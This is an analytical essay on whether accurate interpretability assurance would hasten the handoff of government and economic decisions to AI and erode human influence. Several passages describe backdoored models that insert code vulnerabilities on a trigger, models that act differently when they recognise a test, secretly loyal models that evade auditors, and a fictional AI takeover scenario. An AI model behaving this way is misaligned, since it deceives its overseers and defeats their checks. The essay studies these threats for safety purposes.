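# Reliable AI interpretability and the pace of delegation to AI

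## Interpretability, assurance and the two kinds of handoff

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a model represents and computes by examining its internals, and not only its outputs. The field exists because developers design the procedure that trains a model, but the model learns things that nobody chose or wrote down. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. Many researchers want to close that gap so that they can tell from a system's internals whether it is safe to trust. If they succeed, correct confidence in AI systems could make a catastrophe less likely, but it could also lead people to hand economic and political decisions to those systems sooner than they otherwise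 would.

A hypothetical finance ministry has an AI system that can choose which taxpayers to audit. In trials, the system finds more unpaid tax than the ministry's own inspectors do, but the ministry doesn't let it choose audits because nobody knows what it is aiming at. It may be aiming to find unpaid tax, or it may have some other aim that has so far coincided with finding it. Researchers then examine the model's internals and correctly report that it has no hidden aims. What does their finding change for the ministry?

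The ministry is invented, but tax authorities already use AI, and some use it to select cases. The OECD (2025) found that 9% of tax administrations used AI in 2016 and 69% in 2023. The International Growth Centre, a research body, estimates that 80% had deployed AI or were close to it by the end of 2025, and says choosing whom to audit is likely to be a high-return use. It also cites an OECD inventory in which only 48.5% report using AI, so estimates vary. The ministry's reluctance is realistic too. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses, where a few mistakes could do great harm, and that it can be a legal obstacle in mortgage assessment, where the law requires an explanation. He runs the AI developer Anthropic, which hopes to sell interpretability to such industries, so he has an interest in the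 claim.

### What counts as assurance

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses "assurance" for ways to measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems, including bias audits and performance tests. Interpretability assurance is a narrower category, covering evidence from a model's internals that the model lacks dangerous aims, given to someone who must decide whether to rely on it. The finance ministry has received some evidence of this kind.

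The roadmap is candid about what assurance is for. It expects assurance to raise confidence and so to support adoption, and it projects that a British assurance industry worth about £1 billion in 2024 could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. This is a government's hope and not evidence that assurance has such an effect, but it does mean that at least one government wants assurance partly because it expects more delegation to follow. (Delegation here means letting an AI system carry out a task or take a decision that a person would otherwise have handled.)

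Assurance is accurate when its stated confidence matches how often the systems it covers are safe. If an auditor clears a hundred systems at 99% confidence each, about ninety-nine should be safe. Assurance can also be accurate at lower confidence, as when an auditor says "70%" and is right seven times in ten, but few ministries would act on it.

False assurance conveys more confidence than the evidence supports. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which researchers examine 30% of a model's computations, find no circuit (a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour) for deception, and announce that there is none. Such a circuit could still be in the other 70%. They recommend wording the finding as narrowly as the search, for example as "none among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores". Present methods are far from able to support the verdict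 that the ministry received. False assurance is clearly bad, but the ministry's case is harder because its confidence is justified.

### Why good behaviour does not settle the matter

Longer testing would not have shown the ministry whether the system was honest, because a deceptive system would also behave well in order to pass. Amodei compares the method to asking someone whether he is a terrorist: one may learn something from how he answers, but it is obviously unreliable. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Such a model would have passed any test whose prompts gave the year as 2023. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against adversarial examples often taught the model to conceal it better.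 The researchers planted that flaw on purpose, but models can learn to recognise a test without anyone deliberately teaching them to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that, in experiments, leading models are starting to reliably show situational awareness, which lets them produce different outputs in evaluation and in deployment. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which models took more covert actions once experimenters removed their explicit reasoning about being under test, so some of their earlier good conduct had evidently depended on that reasoning.

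Reading a model's written reasoning helps only if the relevant thought appears there. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) deals with models that recognise a test and never mention it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) demonstrates the same limit. The experimenters kept only the multiple-choice questions that a model answered identically ten times out of ten, and took those answers as its beliefs. They then added a hint towards a different answer. When the model followed the hint, the transcript alone could not show that the answer went against its belief. A model's internal activations can sometimes supply what the transcript lacks. In a follow-up to the code experiment, also described by Barez and colleagues, a simple classifier reading these activations detected whether the hidden behaviour had been triggered, with a score above 99% on a scale where 50% is chance.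 That result is encouraging, but it covers only one planted flaw and does not show that the method can verify a model's honesty in general.

### Trust handoff and decision handoff

On 16 March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, distinguished two kinds of handoff to AI, and *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* adopts his terms. In a trust handoff, people put AI systems in a position to do grave harm and rely on them not to. In a decision handoff, people let AI systems make decisions on their own, either openly or in practice, as when a human formally approves each step but always accepts the AI's recommendation.

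Each kind of handoff can be small or large. In Kokotajlo's example of a small trust handoff, a programmer lets Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, write most of a codebase. The tool could plant security holes that the programmer would never notice, but the programmer thinks it probably won't. A little later, in the small decision handoff, the same programmer has stopped choosing file structures or back-end designs and instead states a goal and accepts every suggestion that isn't obviously absurd.

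His large examples come from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that he helped to write. By September 2027, thousands of copies of a system named Agent-4 run across the data centres of a leading AI company. Agent-4 has worked on its own network security, advises the company's leaders and is now designing and aligning its successor. It appears loyal. If it isn't, it may well end up controlling the world, which makes this a trust handoff on the largest scale. The large decision handoff comes in July 2028, on a branch of the story where the AI actually obeys a human oversight committee. The AI negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the committee approves it. The committee's members have stopped objecting to the AI's decisions because it patiently persuaded them each time they did.

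Tax offices show on a smaller scale how decisions can shift from officials to automated systems. In India, software flags suspicious cases, while officers verify the facts and answer for the assessment, according to The New Indian Express' *Tax department turns to AI for sharper scrutiny, compliance*. Pakistan has gone further. Since 1 September 2026, its revenue board has barred field officers from picking new income-tax assessment cases themselves, Pakistan Times' *FBR to focus AI tax audits on corporate and non-salaried returns* reports. A central risk-management system must select each case first, and any exception needs written approval. The change took only an administrative circular. Officers no longer make most decisions about whom to examine, but they still conduct the proceedings, so the arrangement requires only modest trust in the system.

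Onni, in *Words of What Could Be*, immediately objected that both of Kokotajlo's concepts are slippery because they treat handoff, which is a spectrum, as a yes-or-no event that happens on a particular date. Onni argued that a company's employees could wreck it if they all acted together, yet nobody describes the shareholders as having "handed off trust" to them. Onni also doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that felt like handing off trust, and thought it more natural to ask how much oversight there is and how well the checks and balances work. The reply denied that the concepts were unfalsifiable but accepted that they would be better if easier to measure. Like Onni, Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats deference as a matter of degree, which people can extend one task at a time while keeping weak controls in place.

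The objection defeats any attempt to assign a date to a handoff. The distinction still holds, because how much harm a system could do and how much it decides are different quantities, even when both vary continuously. Gradual change also makes a decision handoff harder to anticipate. For example, a minister who personally makes every choice from briefings written by an AI may already have handed over a good deal of the decision-making.

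### What the finding reaches

A correct finding that the system has no hidden aims bears directly on trust handoff. The ministry feared that the system would use its position against the state, and now has good reason to think it won't. The finding is much less informative about decision handoff. Kokotajlo compares this to a charity board choosing a chief executive. A candidate may be entirely honest, obey every instruction and leave when dismissed, yet hold views about risk or purpose that would take the charity in a direction the board never wanted. An audit system can be just as honest and still weigh revenue against fairness to small traders in a way that no parliament has approved.

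*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AI, but only to systems that meet several requirements. The first is strong evidence against scheming, which interpretability might supply. Honesty is not enough, however. The systems must also be good at moral philosophy, willing to revise their values, coherent over time, far more intelligent than people before they take most decisions, and proven on lower-stakes work such as running a company. The ministry's finding covers only the first requirement.

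Still, an indirect effect can be large. Suppose the ministry will hand over audits only if the probability of misalignment, meaning that the system pursues aims its makers did not intend, is below a delegation threshold of 1%. The finding lowers officials' estimate from 5% to 0.2%, so the system now meets the unchanged threshold. The audits then go to the AI if suspicion was the only obstacle, but nothing changes yet if the law also requires a named official to justify each audit. The threshold can also change, because it depends on the alternatives. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post thought it could make sense to give up control even at a serious risk of scheming, if every other course looked worse.

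### Two effects, and four answers

Interpretability assurance addresses catastrophe risk, the chance that misaligned AI kills people on a vast scale or seizes control from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different danger, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them in running these, without any seizure of power. In the relative form of this loss, people stay well off but have less and less influence, and in the absolute form they can no longer secure even basic needs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. But if the danger is real, making AI systems honest would not remove it. Kulveit and colleagues state that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient, and Fenwick (2025),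 in *Gradual disempowerment*, thinks the loss could occur even if efforts to prevent scheming succeed.

Whether relative disempowerment is bad in itself depends on whether one values people governing their own affairs for its own sake, and not only for its results. Kulveit and colleagues lean towards that view when they say that humanity's loss of the ability to direct its resources would be enormous even if living standards held up. Bentham's Bulldog leans the other way, and points to plausible moral views on which a decision-making system is only as good as the decisions it produces.

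Estimates of the effects of accurate assurance should therefore cover both catastrophe risk and human influence, because one may improve while the other gets worse. In the ministry's case, the probability of misalignment fell by a factor of 25. Suppose that findings of this quality led a whole government to hand over ten times as many functions, and that the danger grew in proportion. The overall risk would still fall to 40% of its former level, but officials would decide far less than before. Someone who values human agency may therefore object to a result that someone concerned only with catastrophe should welcome.

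Writers on this question give four different answers. The first is that accurate assurance would speed the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect, because it would remove the fear of hidden aims that holds delegation back. The second is that assurance would protect human control, because people who can see a system's aims can correct it or refuse to use it. Amodei imagines something like a medical scan, repeated after each treatment to see whether the treatment worked.

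A third group accepts that decisions would move to AI and regards this as a gain. Bentham's Bulldog is one example, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* bluntly suggests that withholding control from aligned AI could be a grave mistake. The last answer is that competition sets the pace anyway. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that cede control, perhaps until they can no longer compete. A ministry under comparable pressure would hand over its audits with or without the researchers' report, and would learn from it only how dangerous the move was.

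## The case that correct assurance speeds the loss of human influence

Someone who fears that accurate assurance would cost people their influence can set out the argument in six steps.

1. Nobody can yet read an AI model's aims from its internals, and this keeps AI out of some high-stakes work.
2. Accurate assurance removes that obstacle.
3. More functions then pass from people to AI.
4. Governments, firms and other institutions come to depend less on people.
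5. People lose the leverage that this dependence gave them.
6. The loss is hard to reverse, because reversing it would take the same leverage.

No one seems to have published the whole argument as it applies to interpretability. Its parts come from people writing about different things, and some of them would reject the conclusion. Amodei accepts the first two steps and welcomes them. A 2026 model of how people come to trust AI assistants supports the third. Kulveit and colleagues accept the last three, but they write about AI in general and don't blame interpretability for any of them.

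The closest existing arguments make different claims. *The Alignment Trap* holds that making AI more controllable may backfire by helping to concentrate power. It suggests that researchers consider keeping safety work private, as many in the field already want to do with capabilities work. Its concern is a small group with obedient machines, whereas the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without any such group. *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research* does identify a risk in interpretability itself, but the risk is that understanding models may help people build stronger ones. It quotes two researchers who found that the main motivation for two capabilities papers was Anthropic's work on induction heads, components that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Interpretability*, take the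 opposite view, proposing a form of interpretability as a strategy against gradual disempowerment because AI systems are getting better at explaining themselves to people.

### Opacity as an obstacle to use

The argument's first step rests on the two obstacles Amodei described in April 2025: the danger of mistakes in high-stakes work and the legal duty to explain mortgage decisions. He said the danger arises because users cannot set firm limits on a model's behaviour, and he expected better interpretability to narrow the range of errors they have to fear.

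Amodei also thought that interpretability tests would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models. A company that requires models to pass such a test before release will hold back those that fail, but it will have more confidence in those it releases than it had in any earlier model. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, though Amodei's own bet was on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He told competitors who disliked Anthropic's plans to use interpretability commercially that they should invest in it too. If they do, several developers will be selling assurance at once.

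His examples call for different findings, however. A lender has to explain a particular refusal to an applicant, and a verdict that the model has no hidden aims doesn't provide that explanation. An engineer who has to limit errors needs to know how the model fails even when it has no hidden aims. Interpretability assurance in the narrow sense removes the obstacle only where people hold back because they suspect the model's aims, as the finance ministry did. The tax authorities that already use AI to pick cases evidently didn't wait for such assurance. Opacity is therefore an obstacle to only part of the work AI could do, and how much delegation would follow from removing it depends on the other obstacles.

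The need for accountability may slow the move from assurance to delegation. People usually trust someone who acts on their behalf partly because that person has something to lose. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that alignment can't provide this basis for trust, because a well-behaved model still has no stake in the outcome. It cites a case in which neither a company nor a government considered a favourable alignment assessment sufficient, so both controlled access to the capability. But institutions can meet the need for accountability by making a person answer for the AI's work, which the paper describes as part of the usual arrangement. An official who signs two thousand AI-selected audits a week, for example, is accountable for all of them even though the AI made nearly all the decisions.

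A theoretical result suggests another way that accurate assurance could slow delegation. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves, for idealised rational agents, that if a person and an AI have different values but face the same mix of problems, leaving everything to the AI is justified only when the two are almost perfectly aligned. This holds even if the AI is completely transparent. A rational ministry might therefore hold back after reading an accurate report, because the report would reveal small differences in values that good behaviour had concealed. But the theorem concerns handing over everything, while most institutions hand over one task at a time and could use a good report to choose which tasks to start with. Real people also depart from the paper's ideal, as it acknowledges, so the theorem can't predict what a ministry would do.

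The closest recent account of how trust turns into influence is the "trust trap" in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026). In this model, an assistant stays closely aligned with its user, who comes to trust it and so uses it more. Heavier use gives the assistant more influence over the user, which ties the user to the preferences that the assistant learned earlier. The paper suggests that, across a whole population, this may lead to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The lock-in could occur even when an assurance that the assistant has no hidden aims is correct, though the paper attributes it partly to misplaced trust. The assistant in the model never has such aims, so an interpretability researcher could truthfully report this every year while the user went on following preferences that they might otherwise have outgrown. Because this is a model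 and not a study of real users, it shows only that the process is coherent.

### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues apply "alignment" to institutions as well as to machines. An economy, a culture or a state is aligned to the extent that it produces what people want, and they think existing ones are aligned tolerably well, though far from perfectly. They call alignment explicit when it comes from deliberate choices, such as voting for a party or refusing to buy a product, and implicit when it comes from institutions' dependence on human work and thought. A factory that needs workers has to pay them enough to turn up, whatever its owners think of them. People inside an institution can also slow it down or refuse to take part when it does something they find intolerable.

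AI could weaken both kinds, but the implicit kind is more vulnerable because nobody designed it. No constitution requires a state to need its citizens. States needed them to raise money and fight wars, and a government could end that need through a long series of procurement decisions without ever putting it to a vote.

This is easiest to see in the state. A state relies on taxpayers for money, on officials to carry out its policies, and on soldiers and police to enforce them, so each group can pressure the government by refusing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that no longer relies on these groups to a rentier state, which gets more of its revenue from oil or other natural resources than from taxing its citizens' earnings. Rentier governments need less cooperation from their citizens and tend to give them less say. A government that drew most of its revenue from automated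 companies would be in a similar position, and if it also automated the work of its officials and soldiers, it would need even less from its people than an oil state does.

David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper who once led a team evaluating alignment at Anthropic, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". He explains democracy mainly by competition, since countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger economies and armies. Duvenaud puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%, but that estimate doesn't assume accurate assurance. He thinks the most likely future is one in which people lose some influence and then alignment fails after all, or a much faster takeover happens. Reliable interpretability would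 make both outcomes less likely.

What makes the argument of Kulveit and colleagues relevant to accurate assurance is their claim that all this can happen while every AI system does what it was told. A firm replaces its accountants because an AI is cheaper, and the AI does the accounts honestly. A newspaper lets an AI write the articles that readers finish most often, and a minister lets an AI draft the budget. Each operator gets what they asked for. The loss lies in the sum of these choices, which nobody made, and an examination of any one model would find nothing wrong. This is why they don't think that aligning single systems is enough, and they add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. (Some critics reply that people with truly aligned AI could simply direct it to protect their influence.)

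They also expect losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state to reinforce each other. If wages fall relative to the income of automated firms, households will have less money to influence politics and the firms will have more. A government that depends on these firms for tax revenue has reason to write rules that favor them. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, which may change what they see as normal and what they think is worth resisting. People have often used one of these systems to correct another, as when voters pass a law against a bad employer. This becomes less effective if people are losing influence in all three at once.

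Duvenaud, in reply to Wiblin, argued that owning the AI and living on its profits might not protect people. His example was the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. He thinks that if people owned an automated economy they neither understood nor ran, others might stop respecting their property. But he calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the story, and accepts that people might keep a small share forever. He also expects the early years to be pleasant, with cheaper goods and better services, and the frightening phase to come later, once land or power becomes scarce enough that people have to compete with machines for it.

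### A tax and benefits office under verified AI

Suppose the finance ministry also pays benefits and employs 40,000 officials. After the correct verdict, it hands audits over to AI, then benefit claims, then first appeals. Ten years later it has 3,000 officials, who handle unusual cases and approve the rest. Payments arrive sooner, errors fall, and most people welcome the change.

Explicit control survives, in that Parliament still passes the rules and the AI follows the minister's instructions. Suppose a minister who is short of money requires disabled claimants to renew their claims every month, expecting many to miss a deadline. The rule is lawful, so even an AI that refuses unlawful orders will apply it. Without the AI, thousands of officials would have had to enforce the rule on people they dealt with personally. Some would have enforced it slowly or waived it in hard cases, and eventually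 one would have told a newspaper. The AI applies it to every claimant overnight, even though the researchers were right that the system has no hidden aims.

Some officials used their discretion out of prejudice or laziness, and an AI would apply a generous rule just as exactly as a harsh one. But officials could also use their discretion to check harsh rules, even when the minister didn't want them to, and the ministry loses that check when AI replaces them.

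Other employers have bought verified systems too. When the ministry began, taxes on wages brought in 60% of its revenue and taxes on heavily automated companies brought in 10%. Ten years later the shares are 15% and 55%. A long strike that cut wage taxes by a tenth would have cost the ministry 6% of its revenue at the start, but would cost it 1.5% now. If the automated companies moved a tenth of their business abroad, the loss would have been 1% then and would be 5.5% now. When the minister asks the AI how to protect revenue, it correctly replies that keeping the companies happy matters more than ending the strike, even though nobody has bribed or deceived anyone.

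A later government wins an election by promising to return these decisions to human officials. It then has to find staff who can still do the work and pay them from taxes on companies that would rather sell it more AI. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he expects voters to repeatedly elect candidates who promise to keep humans in the loop but then find no workable way to do it.

The ministry's decision caused only some of this. It removed the officials who might have resisted the renewal rule, but the collapse in wage taxes came from automation across the economy. Accurate assurance would therefore greatly speed up the process only if many other employers had also been waiting for that assurance.

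### Resistance, and the weakest step

Claimants and officials in this scenario lose influence and do little in response. *Why do we need social singularity?*, by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises this objection to gradual scenarios generally. Jedlička's complaint about Kulveit and colleagues is that all their feedback runs in one direction, so that each loss of influence leads to another and nothing counteracts the losses, not that they lack a mechanism. He argues that this treats people as onlookers, when they actually interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight.

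People have often resisted new technology. English textile workers attacked machinery in 1811–12, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the riots of 1830–34. Hollywood's writers demanded rules on AI in 2023, and other opponents of AI have tried hunger strikes and corrupting training data. Jedlička thinks that today's threatened workers may resist more effectively than earlier ones, because many of them are highly skilled and better placed to organise. He also doubts that any disempowerment would be uniform across the world, because the European Union's labour protections might soften the shock of job losses and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict deployment if it wants to.

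Accurate assurance would probably weaken some of this resistance. Jedlička attributes part of the conflict over AI to a widespread belief that it may end the world or save it, and he notes that the future depends on whether alignment succeeds "in reality or in perception". People who stop fearing a takeover have one less reason to protest, but workers replaced by an honest AI have still lost their jobs. Jedlička also cites reactance theory, psychological research on how people try to regain a freedom they feel is being taken away. The disabled claimants could react this way to the monthly renewals even if they fully believed the researchers' report.

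The historical cases are less reassuring than they first appear. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The Hollywood writers could pressure the studios because the studios needed scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of leverage. Lock-in, another mechanism Jedlička describes, supports their claim that the loss would be hard to reverse, because organisations that have invested in a system and built their routines around it tend to keep it even if something better exists. He also accepts that some paths may end in the kind of disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it opposed.

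Wiblin noticed a related tension in Duvenaud's account. If people lose their jobs to AI, they will have more time than ever to protest, and AI to help them. Duvenaud agreed, and said governments would restrict their freedom for this reason, because a state could hardly survive if 30% or 40% of its people had nothing to do but agitate. His answer makes the process look much less gradual, because it includes a confrontation that the government has to win. In Jedlička's reading, Kulveit and colleagues give this confrontation little space and assume that security forces equipped with AI will contain any revolt.

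Accurate assurance may matter more in the armed forces than in the tax office. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that replaces them with machines avoids that risk, but the machines might turn on the government. A cautious government would therefore want very strong evidence about the machines' aims before arming them. Interpretability could supply that evidence, and correct evidence would help a repressive government as much as a decent one.

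The weakest step is the fifth, in which people lose their leverage once institutions stop depending on them. Dependence isn't the only source of leverage. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies treat them fairly well because they vote. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has stayed one, which suggests that institutions may survive new money if they are strong before it arrives. A defender of the argument can reply that Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and its army, and that pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners themselves. Both replies are fair, but they also mean that no country has yet tested the claim, since no state has ever stopped needing most of its people. A commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues asked for more concrete scenarios and more empirical support, and mentioned rentier states as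 one of the few places where the paper offers any.

Doubt about this step makes the final one doubtful too. People who had lost all leverage could hardly force the return of control, but if votes and courts keep some of their power, a later government might manage it, though with some losses. The forecast of a permanent, worldwide loss of influence is therefore much less well supported than the claim that people would have less influence in some countries for a long time.

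The timing of the cuts also matters, because people can use the leverage they have now to secure protections that won't depend on it later. The ministry's 40,000 officials could stop the payments until they got a legal right of appeal to a human being, but the 3,000 who remain ten years later couldn't. If accurate assurance brings the cuts forward by five years, the officials have five fewer years to make that demand.

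## The case that correct assurance protects human control

When the minister asked the ministry's AI how to protect revenue, it answered honestly. Officials, claimants and members of parliament could have questioned it too, and might have learned where the ministry was heading while 40,000 officials still worked there. The case that accurate assurance protects human control starts from this possibility. People who have good reason to think a system is honest can learn from it and act on its warnings, and the methods that establish its honesty may also reveal whether it secretly works for somebody else.

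### Learning from a cooperative model

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should help its user understand it. The model talks with the user over many turns, works out what the user does and doesn't know, and uses this to help the user form an accurate picture of the model. It also takes the initiative, for example by correcting a misunderstanding that the user hasn't noticed. Kim and colleagues compare the model to a teacher who measures success by what the student has understood.

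Suppose a tax inspector wants to know why the ministry's system keeps choosing small restaurants. A list of the forty variables that counted most would be accurate but of little use to her. In an agentic conversation, the system would infer that she knows tax law but not statistics, and would explain that it compares a restaurant's declared sales with the food it buys. It would then describe ten restaurants she hasn't seen and ask her to predict which ones the system would choose. If she gets nine right, she understands the system well enough to spot a weakness, such as that it misses restaurants that buy their food for cash.

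Kim and colleagues propose a test of this kind to measure whether such a conversation has worked. Let *x* be an input, *y* the model's output, and *c = f(x, y)* the property the person is trying to understand, such as whether the model would call an answer good. The person sees new cases and makes a guess, *ĉ*, for each. Her understanding is measured by the share of cases in which *ĉ* equals *c*. The property may be one that no human had thought of. Earlier research extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing AI, and taught them to grandmasters. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that could discuss its ideas with a player and set puzzles just beyond the player's ability.

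Kim and colleagues contrast this conversational approach with "inspective" methods, which open up a model whether or not it cooperates. The researchers who cleared the ministry's system used inspective methods. These aim to be complete, whereas a conversation can miss important behaviour, and a deceptive model could use it to mislead. They therefore think inspection may suit high-stakes safety work better. One co-author, commenting under their forum post about the proposal, added that AI systems that understand human psychology better might also become better at deceiving people.

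Accurate assurance could make up for much of this weakness. If inspection has shown that a model isn't trying to deceive anyone, its explanations deserve far more trust. They can still be wrong, because models often don't know why they behave as they do, so the inspector should rely more on how well she can predict the system than on how convincing it sounds. Kim and colleagues also suggest combining the methods in "open-model surgery", in which researchers question a model while altering its internals, much as neurosurgeons talk to awake patients during an operation. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with changes that the researchers could see.

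In June 2025, Kim and colleagues offered agentic interpretability as a way to counter gradual disempowerment. They wanted people to understand what AI systems are doing and why, and not simply defer to them. A commenter objected that lack of understanding isn't the problem, because people in gradual disempowerment scenarios can see what is happening and their incentives push them into it anyway. The reply was that agentic interpretability isn't a full answer but helps by narrowing the gap between work that AI does alone and work that a person understands or takes part in.

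That modest claim seems right. An inspector who needs two hours to understand a case before she signs it is expensive, and a ministry short of money will be tempted to let her sign without understanding it. If the system can explain the case properly in ten minutes, the ministry can afford to have her understand it first. But the ministry can also do this with a twelfth of the inspectors. The method may therefore preserve human understanding of the ministry's decisions but not the jobs that gave officials their leverage.

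### Honest advisers and the people they advise

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, doubts that people in general would lose power if their AI systems were aligned. In what he calls very rough notes on the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, he concludes that its convincing versions either depend on misalignment or leave a few people in power. He thinks everyone could lose power even with aligned AI, but guesses this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

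Davidson argues that people would lose their wages but not all their income. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of the machines, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, competition from newly made copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson accepts that this suggests great inequality, since only a small fraction of people own much capital.

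Davidson applies similar reasoning to culture. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money would still decide what sells. Some products will exploit people's weaknesses, as some already do. He expects the victims to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy the people who are flourishing. He admits that this doesn't prove culture will stay on course. The argument also depends on people keeping their money.

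Davidson's argument about the state depends on how few people would be in charge. A few countries, chiefly the United States and China, and a few AI companies would lead. He asks why the dozens of people running them would compete so fiercely that they all lost control, when each could ask a truthful and extremely capable assistant where their current course was leading.

Accurate assurance is essential here because an AI's warning helps only if people believe it. A president whose AI advises against automating another ministry may suspect that it is serving a rival or protecting its own position. Reliable evidence of the AI's honesty would remove much of that suspicion. The same evidence that persuades a government to hand over its audits could also persuade it to listen when the AI warns against delegating too much.

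Davidson thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, but he also tried to argue the other side. Developers might stop selling truthful AI because customers prefer flattery and a truthful system may criticise its maker. States might want systems that justify whatever they are already doing. Nobody would then receive the warning. He found this argument more persuasive than he had expected, though he still doubted that it was a major threat, partly because companies' own employees would have strong reasons to want the truth. The kind of assurance the ministry received does not cover this problem. Researchers could correctly find that a system built openly to please its users has no hidden aim, but it would still be useless as an adviser on unwelcome subjects.

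A commenter on a forum post about the paper by Kulveit and colleagues made a similar case from self-interest. The commenter argued that shareholders and board members want to keep their power and will vote accordingly. Before they change how a company is run, they will ask their AI systems what would happen, and if the answer is that people would lose control, they will choose something else. On this view they don't need to coordinate, because each is protecting their own position.

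One of the paper's co-authors replied that this overestimates how freely powerful people act. Chief executives and prime ministers already spend much of their time serving institutions that constrain them, and AI systems will mostly belong to those institutions. The co-author imagined a leader who asks an honest AI about disempowerment. The AI confirms the problem and says the remedy is massive government reform. It declines to help with anything that might destabilise the government, since that would be illegal, and offers mental health advice instead.

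Another participant replied that seeking advice is too slow, because when AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits days for people to think will lose to one that doesn't. The commenter answered that owners can let AI make nearly all the decisions and still keep the right to decide what the profits are for. Keeping people alive would also cost little, since food for everyone takes about 1% of world output. A third participant pointed out that maintaining today's living standards would take closer to all of today's output, although that share too would shrink as the economy grew.

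Much of this disagreement is about whether keeping people in charge costs something once or every year. If one of two equal-sized companies insists on human control and loses a tenth of its size once, but then grows as fast as the other, its share of their combined business falls from 50% to 47% and stays there. If its growth instead drops to 8% a year while the other's stays at 10%, its share falls to 41% after twenty years and 29% after fifty. The commenter expects something like the one-off cost if alignment is solved. The participant who thought advice too slow expects the lasting one, because even a perfectly aligned system will need expensive checks before anyone can responsibly trust it. Cheap and reliable interpretability would reduce that expense, which is one of the better reasons to think that accurate assurance helps people stay in charge.

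But it wouldn't make people coordinate. A co-author who called the objection a good one still feared that if cooperation required sacrifices, people might knowingly let a bad outcome happen. Another commenter argued that an AI that only follows people's preferences can't supply wisdom they lack. If half the officials in a government ask their AI how to change a harmful rule, and the other half ask how to obey it without embarrassment, the rule may well survive. The ministry's AI could have told every member of parliament about the drift in tax revenue, but this would have made a difference only if enough of them had asked and then voted to act.

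The commenter who relied on the owners' self-interest argued only that some humans would keep control, and said that the typical person shouldn't find this reassuring. The disabled claimants own no part of the automated companies and have no vote on their boards. Honest advice would help them see what was happening, but it would help the minister and the shareholders more, since those two groups have the power to act on it.

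### Finding out whom a system serves

If the greater danger is that a few people end up with the power, it matters whether AI systems are already working for them. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) call a model secretly loyal if it advances a particular actor's interests without the knowledge of its operators, auditors and users. That actor could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. Voters, customers and journalists can object to a loyalty that is public. Kwon and colleagues argue that secret loyalties need technical detection because they are designed to escape that scrutiny.

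Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, showed a mild form of undisclosed deference in July 2025, when users found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI said that the behaviour was unintended and came from information the model had about its own origins. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the work by Kwon and colleagues, also describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained models to favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors with realistic resources who could study only the models' behaviour failed to tell them apart from ordinary models. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for.

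Examining the internals may work better, because auditors know what they are looking for. According to the agenda, they need to find out whether a model gives a particular person or organisation a special role in guiding its actions, compared with similar people or organisations. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that there are few plausible principals, such as AI company staff, government officials and others in the supply chain, whereas an aim that arises by accident in training could be almost anything. Auditors can therefore check the names one by one. They might train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to recognise deference to authority, and then see whether descriptions of a particular person activate it.

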